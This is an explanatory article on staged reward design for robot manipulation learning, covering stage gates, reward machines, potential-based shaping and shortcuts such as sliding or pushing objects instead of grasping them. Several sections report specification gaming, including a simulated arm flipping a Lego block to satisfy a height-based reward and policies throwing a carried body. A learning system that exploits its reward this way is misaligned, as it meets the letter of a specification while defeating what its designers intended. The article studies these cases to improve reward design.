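# Enforcing Stage Order or Permitting Shortcuts in Multi-Phase Robot Manipulation Rewards

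## What is a staged manipulation reward, and what does it mean to skip a stage?

Robot manipulation is the handling of objects by a robot, usually an arm with a gripper at its end. Many of these robots learn by reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries actions, a program scores the results with a number called the reward, and training makes higher-scoring actions more likely. A staged manipulation reward divides the task into phases, such as reaching for an object, grasping it, lifting it, moving it and placing it, with reward available in each phase. Robots trained this way sometimes skip a stage, meaning they reach a later phase without going through an earlier one, and designers disagree about whether the reward should allow this.

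A policy, today nearly always a neural network, is the rule that turns what the robot currently senses into its next action. One attempt at the task is an episode, often a few hundred steps long. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor slightly below 1 for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value, so the same success adds more to the return if it comes sooner. Training raises the expected return. If two ways of doing a task bring the same return, the reward gives no basis for choosing between them, even if they look very different to a person.

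Reinforcement learning starts from a base policy, which may already be trained. Engineers often take a vision-language-action model (VLA), a pretrained model that maps camera images and an instruction to robot actions, and teach it a task from demonstrations before reinforcement learning begins. Most of the trial and error takes place in a physics simulator, and the engineers then load the finished policy onto a real arm. *DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) gives cost and safety as the reasons for not training directly on the hardware.

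### Why designers pay for stages

The simplest reward is a sparse one, given only when the robot meets the success condition, the test of the final state that determines whether the task is done. In *Support2Sim* (2026), where one task is to move a sugar box onto a goal disc, the sparse reward is one for success at the last step and zero otherwise. Such a reward is easy to write but hard to learn from. A policy that begins with random movements almost never puts the box on the disc, so nearly every episode returns zero, and an episode that leaves the box within a centimetre of the disc scores the same as one in which the robot never touches it. The robot then reaches the goal only by chance, as *Improved Learning of Robot Manipulation Tasks via Tactile Intrinsic Motivation* (2021) notes, and learning converges very slowly or not at all. Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) add in *DenseReward*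 that even when the robot succeeds, a single number at the end does not identify which earlier actions deserve the credit.

A good base policy reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) trained a VLA using only a sparse reward of one for success and zero for failure. On ten long simulated tasks, starting from a base policy trained on one demonstration of each, this raised the success rate from 17.3% to 91.7%. But training failed completely when the base policy never succeeded, and the gains were negligible when it succeeded less than about 5% of the time.

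The usual remedy is reward shaping, which means rewarding the robot for intermediate progress. *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Motion Planning via Task Decomposition* (2026) gives an example for pick-and-place. One term grows as the gripper approaches the object, another switches on when the gripper has made contact and closed stably, and a third rewards progress toward the goal. The same paper does not divide its push and slide tasks, which it treats as single steps. The number of stages therefore depends on how the designer expects the robot to do the task, not only on the object and the goal.

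Some direct evidence suggests that feedback during a task helps real robots. Fang and colleagues trained a model to estimate progress from camera images and added its estimate to a real arm's reward. The success rate rose from 60% to 80% for stacking cups and from 40% to 70% for putting a ball in a basket. Improvement was expected, but its size is uncertain because each rate comes from ten trials, making the gains only two and three extra successes.

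### A block on a table

Suppose a block lies on a table, and a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper must get it to a marked region elsewhere on the table. The designer divides the task into five phases, called stages: reach, grasp, lift, move and place. Fang and colleagues use the same five for their training data. But the robot can also lower its closed fingers behind the block and slide it into the region.

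A program must detect stages in order to reward them. A stage indicator tests whether the robot has reached a given stage; Mu and colleagues define it as a binary function of the current state. Such tests can be short. For opening a cabinet door, they replaced a hand-written reward of more than 100 lines with one learned from two yes-or-no tests, whether the robot has grasped the handle and whether the door is open far enough. For the block, a designer might write the following.

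| Stage | Stage indicator | Does a slide pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Gripper within 2 cm of the block | Yes |
| Grasp | Both fingers press on opposite sides of the block | No |
| Lift | Block more than 4 cm above the table | No |
| Move | Block within the outline of the region, seen from above | Yes |
| Place | Block at rest in the region, gripper clear of it | Yes |

If the success condition is that the block lies at rest in the region when the episode ends, the slide meets it.

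Small changes in the tests for each stage alter what counts as skipping one. In the data pipeline of Fang and colleagues, the grasp phase begins when the gripper touches the object, the lift phase when the object leaves the table, and the place phase when the gripper comes within a set distance of the target. Sliding the object to the target would therefore trigger the start of the grasp and place phases and miss only the lift. This does no harm in their pipeline, because a motion planner carries out the five phases in order and the tests only label the recording. If the contact test were part of a reward, however, pushing the object would count as grasping it. For recordings in which the robot later drops the object, the pipeline also requires the object to stay above a height threshold during transport, to make sure that the gripper was holding it and not dragging it. The pipeline tests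 height because a secure hold is harder to test directly.

Even a single project can define the same stage in two ways. The reward in *Support2Sim* counts an object as lifted at 4 cm, but a separate measure of successful lifting requires the gripper to hold the object for one second with every part of it at least 5 cm above the surface it started on.

The success condition usually doesn't check whether the robot went through the stages. In *Beyond Pick-and-Place*, Lee, Devin and colleagues (2021) trained robots to stack oddly shaped objects using a reward with five stages: grasp the top object, lift it, hover over the bottom object, stack, and move the gripper away. Their success test on the real robots checked only the end of the episode, when the gripper had to be open and the centre of the top object had to be within 3 cm of the bottom object's centre horizontally and more than 2.5 cm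 above it.

### Shortcuts, gates and exploits

A shortcut, used here as a neutral term, is any route that reaches a later stage without going through an earlier one. Sliding the block skips the grasp and lift stages, and throwing it would skip careful placing. Many robots deliberately move objects without grasping them, by pushing, sliding, tipping or flipping, which roboticists call non-prehensile manipulation.

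Whether a shortcut is available depends first on the success condition. The 2020 Real Robot Challenge, a competition for learning robots, included a task much like the block task. At the easiest level, the goal for a cube was a random spot on the table, and the challenge's *Details of the Tasks* told entrants that they could solve the level by pushing the cube without lifting it. At the next level, the goal was a fixed point about 8 cm up, which the cube could not reach by being pushed along the table.

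If the success condition doesn't specify how the robot must reach the goal, the designer can add a gate, a condition that withholds a later stage's reward until an earlier stage's indicator holds. *Support2Sim* uses one in its staged reward, which gives nothing for transport until the object has cleared the goal surface. A similar gate on the block would reward progress toward the region only while the block is more than 4 cm up, so sliding it there would bring no progress reward. Strict gating rewards every stage only if the robot has reached all earlier stages in order. A permissive reward is given for the outcome, or for late stages, however the robot reaches them. Many rewards fall between the two, gating one stage but not the others.

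An exploit is behaviour that earns the reward without achieving what the designer wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without stacking the blocks.

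A shortcut skips a stage, and it is also an exploit if the result is not what the designer wanted. The flipped Lego block is both. Sliding the block neatly into the region is a shortcut, but it is an exploit only if the designer wanted more than a block in the region.

### A hint or a requirement

Staged rewards are ambiguous because a stage can be in a reward for two different reasons. It may be a hint, where the designer rewards grasping and lifting to speed up learning, expecting that a robot which does both will find the goal sooner. Or it may be a requirement, something the designer wants for itself. For example, a designer who asks a robot to move a full cup may want it off the table the whole way, because dragging spills the drink or scratches the surface. The final state can look the same in both cases, with the cup standing in the marked region.

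Sometimes the code shows why a stage is rewarded. The simulation toolkit robosuite includes a task in which an arm must lift a cube, and offers two rewards for it. The shaped reward gives up to 1 for reaching, 0.25 for grasping and 1 for lifting. The sparse reward gives the full 2.25 for a lifted cube and nothing for reaching or grasping. Those two stages are evidently hints, since lifting the cube counts as success even if the arm scoops it up without grasping it.

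In *Into My Arms* (2026), by contrast, robots carry objects and people, and holding on to a person is part of the task rather than just an aid to learning. A reward based only on distance to the goal permits throwing and pushing, and it produced them in the harder of two environments with a human body as the load. Of five training runs that differed only in their random seed, one carried the body upside down by the ankles, two launched it into the air, one flipped it through a full turn, and one succeeded. The remedy was a gate that sets the transport reward to zero whenever chosen points on the robot and the body are too far apart. With the gate, every run carried the body in much the same way.

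Most code is less clear than either case. The reward for a cube-lifting task in *FOCUS* (2026) gives reaching a weight of 10, grasping 8 and lifting 15, with a minimum height of 4 cm for the lift. The term for bringing the cube to its goal has a weight of 16 and also includes the 4 cm height as a setting. The weights show how much each term matters to the return, but we can't tell from these numbers whether the designers would have rejected a cube that reached its goal by another route, or whether 4 cm was simply a value that made training work.

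The mistake a designer risks depends on whether a stage is a hint or a requirement. If lifting the block was only a hint, a gate that withholds reward for sliding it rejects a good solution. If lifting was a requirement and the reward is permissive, the robot may drag the cup, meet the success condition and be recorded as a success.

### What the two sides disagree about

Strict gating builds the designer's decomposition of the task into the reward. This is attractive because the designer knows roughly what behaviour to expect, and because robots can settle on poor methods without such guidance. In *Learning a Whole-Body Pivot-Walking Gait for Heavy-Box Transport with a Humanoid* (2026), a humanoid moves a heavy box by pivoting it from corner to corner. When the reward covered the box's progress and some general terms for contact and posture, but not the pivoting itself, training settled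 on dragging the box at a tilt or on unstable pushing. Both moved the box, but unstable pushing is a poor way to move a heavy load.

The case against strict order is that the stages are one person's guess at how the task should go, and they can be incomplete. In one of Lee and colleagues' object sets, the bottom object has sloping sides, and the robot may have to use the top object as a tool to turn it over before it can stack anything. None of the five stages in their reward includes this step.

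A permissive reward lets a policy find methods that the designer did not think of. In a simulated task of moving a can to a pot, every demonstration that Li and colleagues gave their VLA showed the robot grasping the can, moving it and placing it. After training with a reward for success alone, the policy pushed the can to the target instead. They call this behaviour "pushcut", describe it as more efficient than the demonstrated method, and attribute it to the reward, which is the same for a push and a grasp if the task succeeds. The humanoid's unstable pushing also came from a reward that did not specify the method, so such rewards can produce fragile solutions as well as efficient ones.

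Krakovna and colleagues place desirable and undesirable surprises on one spectrum, and write that they have no objective way to tell them apart. For them, the difference depends on whether the specification was right. To get it right with strict gating, the designer has to know a good route in advance, while with a permissive reward the designer has to state everything that matters about the result. That is harder than it sounds, even for Lego. Besides the height of the red block's bottom face, the specification would need to require that the top face be above the bottom one and that the bottom face line up with the top of the blue block. For the cup, a fuller description of the final state would not be enough, because the designer objects to the dragging along the way.

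## How does a reward enforce stage order, and what does a slide earn under each design?

A designer who wants to discourage dragging has to make it earn less than carrying. Comparing the returns of the two routes shows whether a reward does this.

The robot can move the block on the table to the marked region by two routes. On the grasp route, it reaches the block at step 20, grasps it at step 30, lifts it at step 40 and places it at step 80. On the slide route, it touches the block at step 20, and the block is at rest in the region at step 50. Placing the block earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Some designs add a bonus of 1 the first time the robot reaches, grasps or lifts the block. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward at step t counts for 0.99ᵗ of its full value. These numbers are illustrative.

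| Reward | Return of the grasp route | Return of the slide |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse: placing only | 4.48 | 6.05 |
| Stage bonuses without gates | 6.70 | 6.87 |
| Strict gating | 6.70 | 0.82 |

Under the sparse reward, the grasp route returns 10 × 0.99⁸⁰ = 4.48 and the slide returns 10 × 0.99⁵⁰ = 6.05. With stage bonuses, the grasp route earns an additional 0.82 for reaching, 0.74 for grasping and 0.67 for lifting, while the slide earns only the additional 0.82 for reaching. Under strict gating, the slide still earns the 0.82 but gets no reward for placing, because the block reached the region without being grasped or lifted.

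### Rewards that leave the order open

The slide earns more under the sparse reward because it is 30 steps faster, but this advantage depends on when the reward arrives. In *Support2Sim*, the sparse reward comes only at the last step of the episode, so a robot gains nothing by finishing early. If the block task used this rule with 100-step episodes, a successful attempt by either route would return 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 3.66, and the expected returns would differ only if one route succeeded more often.

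A sparse reward can still impose some order through the success condition and the physics of the task. In one task from ManiSkill, a robot simulation toolkit, an arm brings a cube to a goal position. According to *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube*, the task is done when the cube is within 2.5 cm of the goal and the robot is stationary. The code doesn't check for a grasp, but the goal's height varies from 0 to 30 cm, so the robot can push the cube only to the lowest goals and must lift it to the others.

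Stage bonuses without gates make the grasp route more attractive, but a slide still earns the full reward for placing. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, used a reward of this kind to train a VLA called π0.5 to put objects into a container. In simulation, the robot received 0.2 when it grasped the object and 1 when the object was in the container, with a penalty of 0.4 if the object later left it. The robot could earn the 1 without grasping the object. Scaled up to the block example, grasping would earn 2 and placing 10, and the slide would still earn slightly more than the grasp route, 6.05 against 5.95. In the paper's own task, the container makes this shortcut difficult, since a robot can't easily slide an object over the rim of a bowl. In tests on the real arm, they also counted an episode as a success only if the robot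 had grasped the object, which the reward did not require.

Some rewards even credit the robot with stages it skipped. The stacking reward that Lee and colleagues used in simulation in 2021 is an early example. Each of its five stages produces a value R between 0 and 1. The reward at each step is

r = (k + R) / 5,

where R belongs to the highest stage with a value above 0.1, and k is the number of stages below that one. A robot in the third stage, hovering, therefore has k = 2, full credit for grasping and lifting, whether or not it did either. The value for hovering depends only on how close the top object is to a point 4 cm above the bottom object.

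Suppose the robot slides the top object along the floor of the basket until the two objects' centres are 5 cm apart at the same height. The formula gives a hover value of 0.64 and a reward of 0.53 per step. That is more than the 0.40 per step the robot earns if it grasps the object and lifts it to the full 10 cm, but far from the bottom object. The reward therefore enforces the order of the early stages only loosely. Sliding alone can't complete the task, though, because the stacking stage, where the reward is at least 0.80, begins only when the top object is about 4 cm above the bottom one.

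Shi and colleagues use a similar rule in their reward for opening a drawer. The robot earns up to 1 for bringing the gripper to the handle and up to 2 for the fraction by which the drawer is open. Once the drawer starts to move, the reaching term becomes a constant so that the two terms don't conflict. A robot that hooked the edge of the drawer without going near the handle would get the same constant.

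### Gates that check the current state

The simplest gate is a multiplication. Let g(s) be 1 if the indicator of the earlier stage holds in state s, and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is then

r(s) = r_reach(s) + g(s) × r_goal(s),

and moving the block toward the region earns nothing as long as g is 0.

The indicator can test for a grasp, as in the denser reward Shi and colleagues used to train a second VLA, OpenVLA, on the same container task. That reward multiplies a term for the object's closeness to the container by a grasp indicator. The project therefore used both a gated and an ungated reward for one task, but the two models differ in too many other ways for their success rates to show the gate's effect.

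The factor can take intermediate values. In the stacking reward of Lee and colleagues, the lift value is the product of a height term, which rises from 0 at 5.5 cm to 1 at 10 cm, and a term for closing the gripper. The gripper term is 1 when a sensor detects a grasp, but it can reach 0.5 if the fingers close without one. A robot that somehow raised the object with its fingers shut beside it would receive half the lift value.

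Many designers test the height of the object instead. A typical example is the cube-stacking task in Rofunc, a robot-learning library whose code for this task carries an NVIDIA copyright notice. The arm has to put a 5 cm cube on a 7 cm cube. With d as the distance in metres between the small cube and its place on top of the large one, the alignment term is

r_align = (1 − tanh(10d)) × lifted,

where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from 0 toward 1, so that the term grows as the cube gets closer. The indicator "lifted" is 1 when the height of the small cube's centre, minus the cube's edge length, exceeds 4 cm. In other words, the centre has to be more than 9 cm above the table. The centre of a correctly stacked cube is at 9.5 cm, so the gate opens just below the height the cube needs in the end. If the robot slides the small cube against the side of the large one, it earns the reward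 for having its hand near the cube and nothing for alignment.

MotrixLab's *Franka Lift Cube* documentation describes another simulated task, in which the lift reward depends on the cube's height and uses the hand's distance from the cube as a stand-in for a grasp. This reward has a weight of 30 and requires the cube to be above 4 cm with the hand less than 5 cm away. The terms for bringing the cube to its target also depend on the cube's height. The approach term has no height condition and a weight of 1.5. A robot that pushes the cube to a target on the table would therefore earn at most 1.5 per step from these terms, a small fraction of what it would earn for a lift.

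Height gates need a sensible reference point. The lifting task in Isaac Lab Arena's *Environment Setup and Validation* also uses a minimum of 4 cm. Its sample output, from the first training iteration with a nearly random policy, lists a lift reward of 0.105 and a reaching reward of zero. The object starts at a height of 5.5 cm, so it may count as lifted until it settles on the table, even though the robot hasn't lifted it.

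The staged reward in *Support2Sim* places its transport gate relative to the goal surface. It assigns a range of scores to each stage, before penalties:

| Stage | Score |
|---|---|
| Approach | 0 to 1.2 |
| Alignment | about 1.8 to 3.85 |
| Grasp | 4 to 5 |
| Lift | 5 to 5.9 |
| Transport over the goal | 6 to 7 |
| Release | 7 to 8 |
| Success | 10 |

The ranges hardly overlap, so a robot always does better by moving on to the next stage than by perfecting the current one. Closing the gripper counts only when it is near the grasp point and the object is between the fingers. How much the transport gate restricts the robot depends on the task. In two of the four tasks, the goal is the top of another box, so the object has to rise above that box to get there. In the other two, the goal is a disc on the supporting surface, and the robot might also get the object there by pushing it.

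A gate can also favour pushing instead of grasping. Shi and colleagues also trained their models to push a cube into a goal area. The reward term for moving the cube toward the goal becomes active only when the gripper is close to a set position behind the cube, so that the robot makes contact before it earns anything for the cube's motion. The designer intends the robot to push the cube, and an accidental knock from the side would be the shortcut.

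Most of these rewards gate the progress terms but not the success reward. Rofunc's reward for a finished stack checks that the small cube is within 2 cm of the right position horizontally and vertically and that the gripper is more than 4 cm away, but not how the cube got there. This is harmless for a stack, which the robot can't build by sliding. But if a designer gated progress for the block on the table and left the 10 for placing ungated, a slide would still return 6.87, so strict gating has to cover the success reward as well.

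Even with gates, rewards given at every step can make stalling more rewarding than finishing. In Rofunc, the robot receives the lift and alignment rewards at every step but the stack reward only once, when the episode ends. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 per step adds up to nearly 100 over a very long episode, so the stack reward must be large enough to make finishing better than holding the cube above its place. The block example uses one-time bonuses to keep this incentive out of the comparison.

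### Gates that remember what happened

A gate on the current state can only check what is true at that moment. Suppose the robot slides the block into the region and then closes its fingers on it. The block is now in the region and in the robot's grasp, as it would be just before release in a proper carry. A reward needs a record of the order of events to distinguish the slide from the carry.

Temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, can express how much order a designer requires. F p means that p holds now or at some later step. The expression p U q means that q holds at some step and that p holds at every step before it. The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Here "region" means that the block is within the region's outline when seen from above.

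| Requirement | Formula | A way to meet it without carrying the block in |
|---|---|---|
| Be in the region at some point | F region | Slide it in |
| Grasp, and later be in the region | F (grasped ∧ F region) | Slide it in and pinch it there |
| The same, and stay out of the region until grasped | F (grasped ∧ F region) ∧ (¬region U grasped) | Grasp it, let go, then slide it in |
| Hold it without a break from a grasp outside until it is in the region | ¬region U (grasped ∧ ¬region ∧ (grasped U region)) | Grip it and drag it along the table |

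The second requirement is met if the robot grasps the block at any moment and the block is in the region then or later. The robot can therefore slide the block into the region and pinch it afterwards, so the requirement doesn't enforce the order it seems to. The clause ¬region U grasped rules this out by requiring the block to stay outside the region until the first grasp, but it still doesn't require the robot to keep hold of the block. To exclude dragging too, the designer can replace "grasped" in that clause with "grasped and more than 4 cm up". The owner of the full cup would need this version.

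A reward machine can turn such requirements into rewards. It is a finite-state automaton, a set of states connected by arrows, that runs alongside the task. An event such as "grasped" moves the machine along an arrow, and the robot receives the reward attached to that arrow. For the block, the states could be start, reached, grasped, lifted and placed, with one arrow from each to the next. A slide would take the machine only from start to reached, because no arrow leads from reached to placed. Designers can also include several accepted paths in one machine. The policy usually needs to know which state the machine is in, since the same view of the table could otherwise earn different rewards.

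Li, Uz Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Oriented Grasping Using Reinforcement Learning with a Contextual Reward Machine*, built a version for a robot hand that must grasp objects in ways suited to their use. The reward at each step is the sum of two parts,

r = (reward for the action within the current stage) + (reward for the transition, if one occurs).

When the robot reaches the grasp location, the state machine moves from the approach stage to the grasping stage and the policy earns a positive transition reward. Knocking the object out of reach brings a penalty. The state machine has no transition from approach directly to a successful grasp. The design also enforces this order by limiting the robot's actions, so the policy can move the hand but not the fingers during the approach stage. The system succeeded in 95% of 1,000 simulated grasps and 83.3% of 60 real ones. These results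 don't isolate the effect of enforcing the order, because the design also simplifies what the policy observes in each stage.

*Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* (An, De Vincenti and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser arrangement. One-armed, four-legged robots had to pick up a box by its handles and carry it to a target, alone or in pairs. The researchers divided the task into seven stages, numbered 0 to 6, and strictly enforced the forward transitions, allowing steps back only around pickup and release. They enforced the order because robots otherwise tend to take undesirable shortcuts, such as kicking the object to the destination.

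The stage counter enforces the order strictly, but the reward is less strict. The reward adds up the terms for all stages, each with its own weight. A term's weight grows after each episode that ends in that term's stage and shrinks toward a small minimum after any other. The terms for bringing the box closer to the target belong to stage 3. A kick doesn't advance the counter, so early in training it earns those terms only at a low weight. Once the robots regularly reach stage 3, the weight is high, and the published formula has no condition that cancels the distance term for a kicked box. If the robots kicked the box regularly, however, episodes would end in early stages again and the weight would fall.

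An and colleagues accept this overlap on purpose. A robot that can earn reward from a later stage while it is still lifting learns to move toward the target as it lifts. They then trained a second policy to imitate the first without access to the stage counter, and ran this second policy on the real robots. A single robot delivered the box in 8 of 9 trials. A stage counter can therefore enforce order during training without being present in the finished robot.

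### Shaping that cannot change the order

Designers sometimes want to encourage grasping and lifting without changing which behaviour is best in the end. Potential-based shaping does this. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved the central result in 1999, and Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, restate it. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number that estimates how promising a state is. On every step from a state s to the next state s′, the robot receives an extra reward

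F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor.

Over an episode, almost all of this extra reward cancels. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second is discounted once and contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), which removes the first term of the step before. If the episode ends after n steps, what remains is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

When the potential of every final state is zero, the sum is −Φ(s₀), the negative of the starting state's potential. Both routes begin in the same state, so shaping shifts their returns by the same amount. With a starting potential of 0.5, the sparse returns of 4.48 and 6.05 become 3.98 and 5.55, and the slide still earns 1.57 more.

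Potential-based shaping can't change the ranking of the two routes, even if the potential strongly favours a lifted block. If the potential is 1 when the robot touches the block, 2 when it grasps it and 3 when it lifts it, going from a grasp to a lift earns 0.99 × 3 − 2 = 0.97. But each further step with the block in the air subtracts 0.03, and the last step of the episode subtracts whatever potential is left. The one-off bonuses in the earlier example can change the ranking because they are never subtracted later.

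The finished state must have a potential of zero. If it were 3, both routes would earn extra reward, and the slide would earn more because it finishes sooner, so its lead would grow from 1.57 to about 2.0. Müller and Kudenko also limit the potential to 0.9 in tasks where success is worth 1. Without such a limit, the potential subtracted on the last step could exceed the reward for success. Finishing would then earn a negative reward, which would make learning harder.

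The paper's own contribution is to learn the potential from a small vision-language model that compares pairs of camera images and picks the one closer to the goal. The model makes mistakes, but under potential-based shaping they can only slow learning, not change which policy is best. For the same reason, the method can't enforce an order. It can be used to hint at the lift during learning, but a required lift has to be part of the original reward, to which the shaping is added.

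### How reliable a slide has to be

So far the slide has always worked. Now let it succeed with probability q, and assume that a failed slide earns nothing after the first touch and that grasping never fails. Under the sparse reward, the slide has the higher expected return if

q × 6.05 > 4.48, or q > 0.74.

The size of the placing reward cancels out of this condition, leaving a threshold of 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74, the discount for the 30 steps that the slide saves. If grasping succeeds with probability p, the threshold becomes 0.74 × p, so a grasp that fails one time in ten lowers it to 0.67.

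The discount factor therefore determines how unreliable a faster route can be and still earn the higher return. At 0.999 instead of 0.99, the slide would have to succeed 97% of the time. The controller's speed also matters, because the discount applies per step, not per second. If the robot made the same movements but chose an action twice as often, the slide would save 60 steps and, at a discount factor of 0.99, would need to succeed only 55% of the time. Few designers would expect either setting to affect whether the robot learns to grasp.

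With ungated bonuses of 1, both routes earn the 0.82 for reaching, and the slide has to make up for the bonuses it misses:

0.82 + q × 6.05 > 6.70, or q > 0.97.

Larger bonuses can reverse the preference altogether. If grasping and lifting are each worth b, they add b × (0.74 + 0.67) to the grasp route. For a slide that always succeeds, the grasp route is better when

4.48 + 1.41 × b > 6.05, or b > 1.12.

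A designer can thus favour the grasp route without a gate, but the bonus needed depends on how long each route takes, which is hard to know before training. Strict gating does not require this estimate, because the slide returns 0.82 for any value of q.

In all these conditions, q is the success rate in the simulator, because the robot collects its rewards there. Suppose a slide succeeds 95% of the time in simulation but 50% of the time on the real table, where the friction is different. The sparse reward doesn't account for this difference, so training will favour the slide, which has an expected return of 5.75 against 4.48 for the grasp route. At the real success rate, the slide's expected return would be 3.03, and the grasp route would be the better choice if it worked as reliably on the real table as in simulation.

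The returns also don't determine what a robot will learn, because training can reinforce only what the robot has tried. An arm that starts with random movements is likely to knock the block toward the region long before it closes both fingers on the block and lifts it. Once sliding succeeds occasionally, training makes it more frequent, and the robot has fewer chances to discover grasping. With bonuses of 2 for grasping and lifting, the grasp route would return 8.11 and the slide 6.87, but a robot could still settle on the slide because it found that first.

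Designers can influence which route a robot finds first by choosing where episodes begin. In *Support2Sim*, 15% of training episodes started with the hand above the grasp point, 15% with the object in the gripper, and 10% with the gripper holding the object above the goal. Even so, after about three million training steps on each task, neither the staged reward nor the sparse one produced a complete success in the final tests. With the staged reward, the robot lifted and held a banana in 119 of 128 tests, but in the other three tasks it stopped before grasping. These runs can't show whether the gate would have kept a more capable robot from sliding the object to its goal.

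Demonstrations can also make a policy more likely to grasp at first, but this effect may not last. The VLA in *SimpleVLA-RL*, for example, came to push the can instead of grasping it.

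## What have robots done when the reward left the route open?

Several robots, including the VLA that learned to push a can, have found routes their designers hadn't planned. Some of these routes skip the grasp, while others reach it in an unexpected way.

An early case comes from evolutionary algorithms, which score many candidate controllers and build new ones from the best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects surprising results from this field, including an experiment in which a robot arm had to move a small box to different positions. The researchers had disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and they expected the arm to push the box clumsily. Instead, the algorithm found ways to hit the box with the gripper at the right angle, which forced the fingers apart and left the box held firmly between them. The arm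 could then carry the box to many more positions than the researchers had expected.

Wenxuan Zhou and David Held described another case in *Learning to Grasp the Ungraspable with Emergent Extrinsic Dexterity* (2022). A simple gripper had to grasp an object in a way that the surface underneath initially blocked. The policy learned to push the object against a wall, rotate it there and then grasp it, although the reward had no term for using the wall. It succeeded 78% of the time on a real robot. This route adds a step to the usual sequence instead of skipping one. A reward for reaching, grasping and lifting in order would have neither forbidden nor encouraged the push.

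### Pushing the can

Li and colleagues first described pushcut in September 2025, in the original version of *SimpleVLA-RL*. The behavior appeared in RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. The policy learned to push in the can task and in two others that required placing object A to the left or right of object B, for which the demonstrations had shown grasping.

The base policy was a version of OpenVLA trained to imitate 1,000 demonstrations of each task. It then trained in 1,000 simulated scenarios per task and received a reward of 1 only for success. The target positions are on the table, so an object can reach them without being lifted.

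The training method, called GRPO, compares attempts that start from the same situation. The policy makes eight attempts, and each attempt receives a score

A = (R − mean of the eight rewards) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards),

where R is its own reward. Training makes the actions in attempts with positive scores more likely and those in attempts with negative scores less likely. Suppose two attempts succeed by grasping, one succeeds by pushing and five fail. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each success scores 1.29 and each failure −0.77. The push and the two grasps receive exactly the same score, and every action within an attempt shares it.

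Training can make one route more common than the other even when both earn the same score for the same outcome. Suppose that pushes succeed half the time and grasps 30% of the time. With the scores above, a push averages +0.26 and a grasp −0.15, so training shifts the policy toward pushing. In the block example, the discount let a slide earn more than a grasp even if it was less reliable. Here the reward has no discount, and pushes become more common mainly because they succeed more often.

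Speed can still help indirectly. RoboTwin attempts end after 200, 400 or 800 steps, depending on the task, and the demonstrations for the can task last 151 steps on average. Under the shortest limit, a robot that misses its first grasp may not have time for a second, while a quick push leaves more time for corrections. The published training formula also divides each attempt's contribution by its number of actions, so an action in a short success gets more weight than one in a long success.

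Li and colleagues also made it easier for the policy to depart from the demonstrations. They raised the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.6, which makes the policy try unlikely actions more often. They loosened the limit on how far one update can raise an action's probability, from a factor of 1.2 to 1.28. They also removed the usual penalty for moving away from a reference policy, partly because it might discourage new behaviour. Success rates on the LIBERO-Long tasks were similar with and without it. That comparison doesn't show whether the penalty would have kept the robot grasping the can, because the pushing appeared in a different benchmark.

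### How much the pushing helped

Success rates rose in all three tasks where the policy learned to push. Li and colleagues repeated the training with a weaker base policy trained on only 100 demonstrations per task.

| Task | Demonstrations | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the can to the pot | 100 | 9.4% | 51.6% |
| Move the can to the pot | 1,000 | 28.1% | 61.2% |
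| Place A to the left of B | 100 | 7.8% | 25.0% |
| Place A to the left of B | 1,000 | 37.5% | 45.3% |
| Place A to the right of B | 100 | 7.8% | 27.2% |
| Place A to the right of B | 1,000 | 28.7% | 37.5% |

These gains could come from pushing, better grasping, or both. Li and colleagues don't report how many of the successful attempts were pushes, so the table doesn't show which.

The push may not explain the gains, because tasks that a robot can't do by sliding things across the table also improved. With 1,000 demonstrations, success at lifting a pot rose from 10.1% to 64.1%, and at picking up two bottles from 29.7% to 68.3%, so the training evidently improved ordinary handling as well. The average gain across the twelve RoboTwin 2.0 tasks in the main comparison was 30.5 percentage points. The can task gained 33.1 points, close to the average. Placing A to the left of B gained 7.8, the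 least of the twelve, and with 100 test scenarios per task, some of that could be chance.

The can result is more suggestive for the weaker base policy, where the gain of 42.2 points was by far the largest among the five tasks tested with 100 demonstrations. Picking up two bottles, which started at 1.2%, gained only 3.1 points. The can task may have gained more because pushing a can takes less precision than grasping it, so a policy that grasps poorly can still find a route that works. But the can task also started from a higher success rate than the bottles, which gave reinforcement learning more successful attempts to learn from.

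Li and colleagues ran their hardware tests on tasks in which they had not reported pushcut. They trained policies entirely in simulation and tested each in 50 trials on a real two-armed robot. Reinforcement learning raised success from 38% to 70% for stacking bowls, from 2% to 10% for placing an empty cup, from 0% to 14% for picking up a bottle and from 30% to 60% for clicking a bell. The average rose from 17.5% to 38.5%, which supports the training method but doesn't show that a real robot could push the can reliably. The 2026 conference version adds no hardware test of pushcut.

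### What the finding says about outcome rewards

Li and colleagues treat pushcut as an argument for rewarding only the outcome. They reason that rewards for intermediate steps impose "procedural constraints", while a reward for success leaves the policy free to find methods that nobody demonstrated. They compare it to the "Aha Moment" of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that developed new reasoning patterns during reinforcement learning. Whether pushing the can was a good solution also depends on whether it needed to be lifted.

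The 2025 version adds that training gradually eliminates less efficient behaviour. The reward only partly supports this claim, because a slow success earns the same 1 as a fast one. Training reinforces a slow route less if it fails more often or runs out of time, and dividing by attempt length somewhat favours short successes. The description of pushing as more efficient is plausible, since the robot doesn't have to close its gripper, lift the can or set it down, but Li and colleagues don't give completion times for the two routes.

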